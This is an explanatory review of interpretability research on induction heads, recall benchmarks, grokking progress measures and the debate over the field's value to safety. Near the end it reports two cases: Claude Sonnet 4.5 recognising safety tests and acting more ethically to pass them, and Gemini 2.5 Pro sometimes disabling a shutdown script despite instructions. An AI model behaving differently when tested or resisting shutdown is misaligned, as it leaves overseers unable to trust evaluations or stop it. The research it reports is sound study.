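
*Zoology* (Arora and colleagues) made the recall test harder by using a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and requiring models to recall several values from the same sequence. After "A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1", for example, the model might have to give the values for both C and A. Work on this benchmark suggested that models with a fixed-size state could succeed only if the state was about as wide as the sequence was long, which would remove much of the advantage of a compressed state.

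Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the training settings explained a good part of these failures. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, many of them on Mamba, a state-space model by Gu and Dao. Mamba's matrices change with the input, so what its state stores depends on the text. Its accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates but almost perfect at a few, some of which the original experiments had skipped. With a well-chosen learning rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than the width of its state. Hyena also improved, but remained well behind transformers when its state was narrow. A low score on a recall test may therefore reflect the learning rate more than the model's design.

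Among models with only one layer, Mamba could solve the task, but an ordinary transformer did no better than guessing at any width tested. Adding a simple convolution, which mixes information from neighbouring tokens, let the one-layer transformer solve it too. This is close to the smeared-key result, on a different task. It doesn't show that smeared keys inspired the change, because convolutions were common in neural networks long before 2022.

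Neither good recall nor a sudden drop in loss is enough to show that a model uses induction heads. Mamba recalled well, but in most settings its training was smoother than the transformer's, and Okpekpe and Orvieto found no clear sign of induction heads forming. The one-layer transformer showed a drop in loss like the one that accompanies induction heads, yet it never learned the task.

### Adding copying exercises to the training data

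If induction heads are useful, a developer might try to strengthen them by giving a model more text to copy. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz tested this with a method called Bi-Induct, which mixes short artificial snippets into ordinary training text. In the main version, each snippet is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A control version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third version picks one of the two orders at random each time.

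At the start of training, about half of the natural passages came with a snippet. This share fell steadily to zero by the end, averaging one snippet per four passages. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three runs of each kind, and compared them with models trained only on natural text. They gave all models of the same size the same compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

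The snippets strengthened induction heads in the two smaller sizes. Strong induction heads were about three layers closer to the input in the 0.13-billion-parameter model and two layers closer in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They were also slightly more numerous, with five instead of three in the smallest model and eight instead of seven in the next. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had higher peaks in earlier layers, and 12 heads with positive scores, against 6 in the model trained with forward snippets. The paper's claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity is therefore too strong.

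The best Bi-Induct version and the natural-text model had nearly the same average scores on 14 standard benchmarks. They scored 24.3 and 24.2 respectively at 1 billion parameters, 23.9 and 23.6 at 0.5 billion, and 22.5 and 22.7 at 0.13 billion. The tests may have been too hard for these models, since guessing gets about 25% on a benchmark with four options per question, such as MMLU.

Sabry and Belz also tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, with ten examples in each prompt. The tasks came from the collection that Todd and colleagues built to study function vectors. The models did about equally well at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the one trained only on natural text was clearly better.

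They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores and, as a control, an equal number of random heads. The table gives the change in average score on these 19 tasks relative to the intact model, along with perplexity on natural text the models had not seen.

| | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only: perplexity | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Natural text only: induction heads removed | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
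| Natural text only: random heads removed | +17.0% | −4.2% | −4.0% |
| Forward snippets: perplexity | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Forward snippets: induction heads removed | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| Forward snippets: random heads removed | +7.3% | +3.8% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads harmed the model trained only on natural text more than any of the Bi-Induct versions. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on, while Bi-Induct's snippets produce extra heads that can stand in for one another.

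This conclusion is plausible but not secure. They describe the ablation as removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, but none of the models has more than 24 heads per layer, so they removed one head from every layer, or between 4 and 8% of the total. They also chose the heads by induction score alone and, unlike Yin and Steinhardt, did not spare function-vector heads. The tasks came from the same collection that researchers use to find function-vector heads, so some of the damage may be unrelated to induction.

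The results for the smallest models are especially hard to interpret. Removing random heads raised one model's score by 17%, which suggests that the scores are very noisy. Shuffling the answers among the examples did not lower the smallest models' scores, so they were probably not learning the tasks from the examples.

Bi-Induct raised every model's perplexity on natural text, although the increase shrank from 4.0 in the smallest model to 0.8 in the largest. Part of the increase may have come from the snippets displacing natural text. A developer who checked only the induction scores of the two smaller models would have judged the method a success. Sabry and Belz argue that anyone who designs training data to strengthen a mechanism should also check whether the model comes to depend on it and still handles ordinary text as well as before.

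The same check would be useful for other plans to steer training through induction heads. For instance, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that predicting when the heads form could help developers choose datasets and train more efficiently.

According to Sabry and Belz, Zisman and colleagues (2025) took systems that learn new tasks from context by trial and error and gave them induction heads that match several tokens at a time, which made training more stable and reduced the data needed. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models tend to get stuck repeating themselves because their induction heads are too dominant, and propose restraining those heads to make the output more varied.

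### How much of this served safety

Almost all of this work was meant to make models more capable or cheaper to run. Designers used the recall tests to find alternatives to attention that predict text well and handle long inputs more efficiently. The study of repeated data helps developers avoid wasting a model's capacity. Hernandez and colleagues say that interpretability could help anticipate safety problems in more powerful models, but they measured loss, copying and prefix matching. Aoyama and Wilcox instead wanted to understand how well language models represent human reading.

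Bi-Induct was partly connected to safety, because Sabry and Belz hoped it would make useful induction heads appear with less compute and so let researchers study the responsible circuit sooner. Restraining heads that cause repetition makes a model more reliable, but repetition is a minor fault compared with the deception or reward hacking that safety researchers worry about. Nobody in these cases used induction heads to detect a dangerous ability or to decide whether to continue training a model or release it.

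Some of the architecture work could make such monitoring harder. If developers replace attention with designs like Mamba, researchers can't assume that the new models will contain the mechanisms they found in transformers. They could still run a behavioural recall test, but they couldn't compute a prefix-matching score, which requires attention heads.

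## Whether progress measures have been used beyond small arithmetic networks

Nanda and colleagues presented their work on modular addition as a proof of concept. They wrote that larger models would probably require automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task, and hoped later researchers would learn to predict when abrupt changes would occur. Some measures now work on more than one task, but hardly anyone has predicted an abrupt change in advance.

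### Different measures for addition and multiplication

The smallest step beyond modular addition is to other modular arithmetic. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as $ab+b$, all modulo 97. They proposed two progress measures. Both start by splitting a table of the network's weights, such as the vectors that represent numbers, into cosine and sine waves at 48 frequencies.

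Fourier frequency density is the share of waves that are more than half as large as the largest one. If five frequencies dominate, the density is about 0.1, and if all the waves are equally large, it is 1. The Fourier coefficient ratio compares the size of the cosine, $c_k$, with the size of the sine, $s_k$, at each frequency:

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{k=1}^{48}\min\left(\frac{c_k}{s_k},\frac{s_k}{c_k}\right)$$

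It is close to 1 if the two are balanced and close to 0 if every frequency is almost all cosine or almost all sine.

The density is a good measure for addition because the network ends up using only a few frequencies. The multiplication networks used all the frequencies about equally, but mostly as cosines, so the ratio is the better measure for them.

Number theory suggests why multiplication looks so different from addition. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 12 is 5 modulo 7. A network could likewise multiply by adding angles if it ordered the numbers by their exponents. But a cosine and sine pair in that order spreads evenly over all the frequencies when we rewrite it as waves in the ordinary order. The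 network's method may be as simple as the one for addition, even though using so many frequencies makes it look complicated.

Furuta and colleagues' transfer experiments fit this explanation. Number vectors from a trained addition network did not help a new network learn multiplication. The layers between the number vectors and the output did help when training data was scarce, although the researchers kept those layers frozen.

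Researchers need to know roughly what form the solution will take before they can choose a measure. The patterns for addition and multiplication both appeared in networks trained on $ab+b$, but networks that failed to generalize on harder polynomials showed no clear pattern. Measures based on frequencies are unlikely to work for language models, because most of what a language model learns has no natural set of frequencies.

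### Waves in language models that add

The addition circuit seems to have carried over better than the measures. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so a model has to work out how large the answer is as well as its remainder. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that language models' MLPs mostly use low-frequency waves to estimate the size of the answer, while their attention layers mostly use high-frequency waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the low frequencies and were less accurate. Giving a pretrained model's token vectors to an untrained model fixed this.

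Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. As the numbers increase, their position around the circle repeats while their height keeps rising. Based on interventions on the models' activity, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by combining these helices with a version of the clock algorithm, a name they took from the work on grokking.

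Zhou, Fu and colleagues then used waves to design a new way of giving numbers to a model, which they describe in *FoNE* (2025). It represents a number $x$ by the pairs

$$\cos\frac{2\pi x}{10^i},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10^i}$$

with one pair for each digit. For 47, the first pair is an angle of 0.7 of a turn, which gives the last digit, and the second is 0.47 of a turn. On six-digit addition, they report reaching 99% accuracy with 64 times less training data than with the usual ways of splitting numbers into tokens. They credit the idea to the discovery that pretrained language models learn such waves, so the link to grokking is indirect.

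This use of the circuit is for designing a model rather than monitoring one. None of the three papers aims to forecast when a model will learn to add.

### A measure that needs no circuit

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same outputs.

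Suppose a network has only two weights. If its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc with an area of $\pi\epsilon$. If its loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight makes no difference, and the settings form a strip with a width of $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of its value shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. In general, leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the volume of good settings near a solution shrinks as

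$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower value means a more degenerate solution, which we can also think of as a simpler one.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint, let the weights wander randomly nearby with a preference for low loss, and see how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is

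$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the wandering favours low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They gave the model two layers and no MLPs so they could compare their results with the work on induction heads. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of the coefficient flattened, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

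| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model became much better at using context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

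The coefficient could therefore mark when the induction circuit was forming even if nobody knew the circuit existed. Restricted and excluded loss can't do this, because researchers must know about the waves to calculate them. But the coefficient doesn't show what has changed, so Hoogland and colleagues identified the changes with measures such as the prefix-matching score, which came from earlier work on the circuit.

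They also trained a network of about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. After the network had learned to do this, the coefficient fell substantially between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During this time, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its last normalization step (which rescales the vectors) went to zero. A developer would want to know about this change, but a loss averaged over typical inputs would not reveal it.

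The evidence that the coefficient matters is still correlational. Hoogland and colleagues say future work should try to establish a causal link, and a later version of the paper changed "Drives" in the title to "and". They expect only large changes to show up in the curve. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, but they applied the estimate throughout training. Because a plateau is recognizable only once the curve has flattened, the method is better for dividing up a completed run than for giving a warning during one.

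According to Barez and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) later refined the measure by estimating the coefficient for one attention head at a time in a two-layer transformer. Heads with the same function followed curves of similar shape. The analysis also revealed a previously undescribed circuit that handles common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. This is probably the best evidence that the coefficient can lead researchers to a mechanism they weren't looking for. However, estimating it takes a lot of computation, and the refined version has so far worked only on toy models.

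Others have applied the coefficient and related methods to much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) mentions Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion. It notes that researchers had no independently identified mechanism at this scale against which to check the estimates. They also had not shown that the coefficient adds anything to Fisher information, an older measure of how important each weight is. *Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as something to target as well as measure, on the theory that it helps determine which of several equally accurate solutions a network will favour.

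According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

### Changing how a model learns grammar

The closest match to a progress measure in a language model is the attention between grammatically related words studied in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. This attention appears abruptly, and the models' grammatical ability jumps shortly afterwards. Both changes are still abrupt when measured with continuous scores, so they are not artefacts of pass-or-fail tests.

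This evidence is stronger than a correlation because suppressing grammatical attention during training held back the ability. Suppressing it only briefly produced a better model than leaving training alone. The researchers' explanation is that grammatical attention competes with other useful strategies, and a model that relies on it too early develops them less. A finding about the model's internals therefore suggested a change to training that improved the result, although the researchers made that change themselves, in an experiment.

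The attention score jumps instead of rising steadily, so it is not quite a progress measure in Nanda and colleagues' sense. It also gives little earlier warning than the loss curve, which drops sharply at the same time as the heads change. Unlike the loss curve, though, it indicates which ability is about to improve. The researchers knew where to look because earlier studies of fully trained models had found heads of this kind.

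Barez and colleagues mention a case in which it is harder to tell from a model's outputs what is changing inside it. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed while models' factual knowledge was on a plateau, and that performance then improved rapidly.

### Looking for grokking in language-model pretraining

A language model usually sees most of its training text only once, so researchers can't wait for it to fit a small training set and then watch its score on unseen cases. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalization, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks for mathematics, programming, common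 sense and specialist knowledge. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts the model used most for each text and built two measures from this "pathway". Pathway distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text's list of experts into another's. Pathway consistency is how smoothly the selection of experts for a text carries over from one layer to the next. Both measures need only the training texts and take almost no computation.

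After the model had memorized the texts, their pathways became smoother and more alike. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints.

| Measure | Mathematics | Programming | Common sense | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
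| Loss on separate validation data | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

(The paper's formula for consistency gives lower values for smoother pathways, but its correlations treat higher values as smoother.)

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues sampled only ten checkpoints and left out those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. Judging by the exact values of the rank correlations they report, each was probably computed from four to six checkpoints. With so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of training steps, will correlate strongly with accuracy. Pathway distance is also low very early in training, when most texts take nearly the same route, so a low value by itself doesn't show that a model generalizes.

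It is also doubtful that this is grokking. The paper acknowledges that the loss on a text can become low before the model has seen that text. In those cases, the model can't have memorized it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the extra training before each test makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining.

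Muckatira and colleagues instead divided the test cases into exposed and unexposed pairs. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested whether the models preferred sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

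On five kinds of grammatical test, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the others. A sixth kind showed no delay. The researchers began with 67 kinds and kept only these six, excluding tests that the models learned too early, too late or not at all, and tests that didn't suit the method. When they divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they did not get delays this long.

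The delay may still have a simpler cause than a move from memorizing phrases to learning a rule. Phrases in the training text tend to contain more common words, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models learn frequent tokens earlier. Muckatira and colleagues did not match the exposed and unexposed phrases for word frequency. They also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had started to get that pair right.

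A few attention heads began to attend more to the word that determines the correct form, and it generally became easier to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the models' internal activity. These changes happened around the same time as accuracy improved, so they gave no clear early warning. The researchers suggest that developers could use the delay to decide when to change the mixture of training data. That would require suitable test sentences and a search of the training text, but no knowledge of any circuit.

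### What developers watch during large training runs

Hoogland and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Muckatira and colleagues all worked with small models or with checkpoints released by others. None of them describes a developer changing a large training run in response to their measurements.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, say that AI labs use scaling laws to predict a planned model's loss, and look for problems early in a run if its loss departs from the prediction. They appear to base this on personal communication, since they know of no clear public account. This monitoring needs only the loss curve and smaller models to extrapolate from.

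Biderman and colleagues want developers to be able to do the same for abilities, biases and safety. For example, they suggest that a developer who saw a model starting to memorize sensitive text could change the training data before the model had fully memorized it. Earlier work had found that a partly trained copy of a model was better than smaller finished models for predicting what the finished model would memorize, but still could not reliably identify which texts those would be.

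## What critics and defenders of interpretability conclude from the two results

Hardly anyone disputes that the two mechanisms exist. Even Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT and one of the field's most persistent critics, wrote in 2023 that the study of modular addition left almost no doubt about how its network worked. But he and other critics doubt that explaining a small network, or one mechanism in a large one, helps make advanced models safe.

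### Whether the tasks were too easy

In a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, Casper argues that safety researchers need interpretability tools to find faults in high-stakes AI systems, yet they mostly test these tools on toy tasks. The researchers he criticizes don't explain in their papers why they chose those tasks. A team that tries several tasks and publishes only the one it managed to explain will make its method look better than it is. Casper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the ones that look significant.

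Casper also complains that people can guess the solutions to these tasks in advance. A programmer can write modular addition in one line, but people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. He therefore expects dangerous failures in advanced systems won't have such simple mechanisms. Guessing mechanisms by hand also takes a lot of expert labour, so he thinks safety researchers who do this kind of work should focus on automating it.

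Together, these points make a strong objection. If researchers pick ten tasks because they look tractable and then explain all ten, they learn very little about how much of a large model's behaviour they could explain.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason to expect large models to be different. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, a far smaller program might do the same job. Short explanations also tend to leave out rare cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott think risks often arise.

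The essay's argument fits both induction heads and grokking, though it mentions neither. The addition network has a short explanation because addition has a short rule. The short description of an induction head leaves out much of what the head does, even in a two-layer model.

The charge of picking convenient tasks is weaker for modular addition than it looks, because Power and colleagues had already reported grokking on such tasks and Nanda and colleagues were working on an existing puzzle. Knowing the task also didn't reveal the mechanism. Few programmers would think of adding numbers by rotating angles, and researchers who knew their networks were combining permutations still disagreed about how they did it. This answers Casper's point about guessing, but it isn't encouraging, because large models will be much harder to explain than the tiny networks these researchers disagreed about.

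Casper also set two puzzles himself, so researchers could not choose a task that suited them. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes both puzzles. One was to find the rule behind the labels used to train a small image classifier, and the other was to find the rule behind a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Researchers solved both, although Casper had reservations about the second solution, which explained how the network worked but didn't recover his rule. Both were toy networks, so the solutions don't answer the objection about scale.

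Induction heads answer the objection that findings from small models may not apply to large ones better than grokking circuits do. Researchers found the heads in a two-layer model and then in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so studying the small model did help them know what to look for in large ones. But the small model was a poor guide to how much the heads matter, since Yin and Steinhardt later found that other heads contribute more to few-shot learning in larger models.

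*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, relies on this kind of transfer. It argues that researchers with a fully interpretable GPT-1 would learn a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2, so methods that can't scale to the largest models could still be a necessary step.

### Whether understanding counts before anyone uses it

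Casper judges an interpretability tool by whether it helps people predict how a system will handle new inputs, control it by changing its weights, or replace it with a simpler program. He also wants researchers to compare the tool with every other method for the same job. He says that both the induction-head paper and the modular-addition paper show little engineering value by this standard.

The two papers meet part of his standard. Olsson and colleagues correctly predicted that smeared keys would help a one-layer model, and Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their network's neurons with formulas. However, there was no practical need for a better one-layer language model or another way to add, and neither team was competing with other methods on a practical problem.

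Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher, describing the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and saying that no finding has held up over time. Their example closest to the two results is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

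This supports the critics' view that such work is slow and its results fragile, but they judge the whole field too sweepingly. Later ablations confirmed that models rely on induction heads for verbatim copying. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a narrower complaint, joking that researchers may be on track to explain how language models do regex, a tool for matching patterns in text. The post says this is a feeling and not a real argument.

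*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives two reasons to seek understanding that has no immediate use. First, it can distinguish explanations that are hard to separate by watching behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming (hiding its real aims). The post compares this to using a debugger, which lets programmers see a program's internal state instead of inferring it from the output. Second, future AI will probably look very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

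One respondent to the post argues that no human could hold a full explanation of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for a partial one is already close to the pragmatic approach the post opposes. Chris Potts of Stanford takes a position between the two sides in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He credits long study of attention mechanisms, much of it informal, with fundamental improvements to models, but also urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

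### How Nanda revised his view

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2022 that grokking probably had little relevance to real models and that the project's techniques didn't really generalize. He valued the project as an example of how understanding a network can explain a confusing phenomenon. He also thought people had made slightly too much of induction heads forming at about the same time in every model, since his preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depended on training settings. Aoyama and colleagues later found that the timing depended strongly on settings other than the ones he had in mind.

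Neel Nanda has changed his mind about how much reverse-engineering can achieve. In a contribution to *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), a post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, he said he wanted a large field that prized rigorous scientific understanding. He thought interpretability had done little for either safety or capabilities so far, mostly because researchers weren't yet good at it. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024.

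In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Nanda said the hope of fully understanding models hadn't worked out. He called himself a convert to probes of a model's internal activity, because they are simple and boring but work.

Nanda's team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team was disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse-engineering and now wants researchers to tie each project to a safety goal and check their progress on an objective task. The task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. The smeared-key experiment would qualify as such a test, but its link to a safety goal is much less direct.

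*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* breaks most sharply with the earlier work in its view of small models. It advises researchers who want to explore freely to start in a setting that looks useful from several perspectives, and it excludes toy models and tiny language models. The team thinks these are so different from the most advanced models that researchers may end up studying quirks that don't carry over. It still sees room for great projects on small models, but it holds such projects, which would include reverse-engineering a modular-addition network, to a higher standard.

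Nanda's team argues in a post that additional researchers would usually do more good on practical problems than on ambitious reverse-engineering. The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, and Nanda hasn't withdrawn his account of how the network adds. One commenter objects that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so choosing projects by their expected impact may steer people away from the most important science. In the post, the team accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest insights, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they find it appealing.

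### Lessons, methods and trained researchers

Olsson and colleagues hoped that studying one phase change closely would yield general lessons about others, including dangerous ones. That hope is still mostly unfulfilled, since researchers can't yet forecast an abrupt change whose mechanism they don't know. Even the measures for modular addition depend on knowing what the network had learned by the end of training.

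Defenders can make a better case that interpretability work developed useful methods and skills. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that most of the field's contributions to safety are methods, because facts about today's models rarely apply directly to future ones. It also says interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other safety problems.

The post's main example is Anthropic's safety test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

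This is good evidence that people who know how to work with a model's internals can help with safety, but weak evidence that the field first needed to explain induction heads or modular addition, because the method doesn't require identifying a circuit. The method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate technique for breaking a model's activity into interpretable parts.

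Hobbhahn and Chan report that Nanda's account of the grokking work circulated widely among academic interpretability researchers after a thread about it went viral. MATS credits him with about 50 alumni, although its profile of him doesn't connect them to that project. Hendrycks and Hiscott might see this attention as a drawback, since they worry that interpretability draws effort away from more effective research.

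### Whether such findings speed up capabilities

Chan, who co-wrote the modular-addition paper, and Hobbhahn worry that interpretability findings may help people improve models' capabilities faster than their safety. A finding might improve a model directly or inspire someone to design a better one. Interpretability tools might also help engineers improve models with fewer experiments.

They could name only two capability papers that interpretability had probably made a difference to, and both teams had confirmed that the induction-head work was a core motivation. These were probably the papers on H3 and Hyena, the replacements for attention that *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses as a real example of the danger.

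Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warn against taking much comfort from the short list of cases. If methods that are more useful for safety also tend to be more useful for capabilities, interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it isn't yet good enough to do much for either.

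Casper responds that much of this research may not matter to engineers for either purpose. Nanda was more concerned about direct effects, like those of induction heads, than about vaguer risks, which he thought were outweighed by the benefits of a large, open field. He would have been surprised if his grokking work helped anyone improve models.

One commenter on the case study knew of no capability advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Other commenters replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in safety. They argued that general insights into networks will mostly be used to improve capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities and they are easier to improve. One of them recommended studying the values of models instead, because those findings would be harder to use for anything except safety.

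The objections that interpretability work is useless and that it is dangerous can both be true if the work helps capabilities but not safety. The known uses of induction heads partly support this view, since architecture designers have used them more than anyone monitoring models for danger. But there are few such cases, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What researchers would have learned anyway

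Much of the disagreement depends on what people would have discovered without examining a network's internals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team gives an example where simpler methods were enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

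The team had expected working with model internals to bring special rigour, but reports that it doesn't seem to. A critic could say the same of the two results. Researchers could already see the jump in in-context learning from losses at different positions in a text, and designers had tested networks on recall long before anyone described induction heads.

Grokking is a harder case for the critic. The shrinking weights might have cast doubt on Millidge's idea of random drift, but only an analysis of the circuit showed what was forming in the network while its loss curves were flat.
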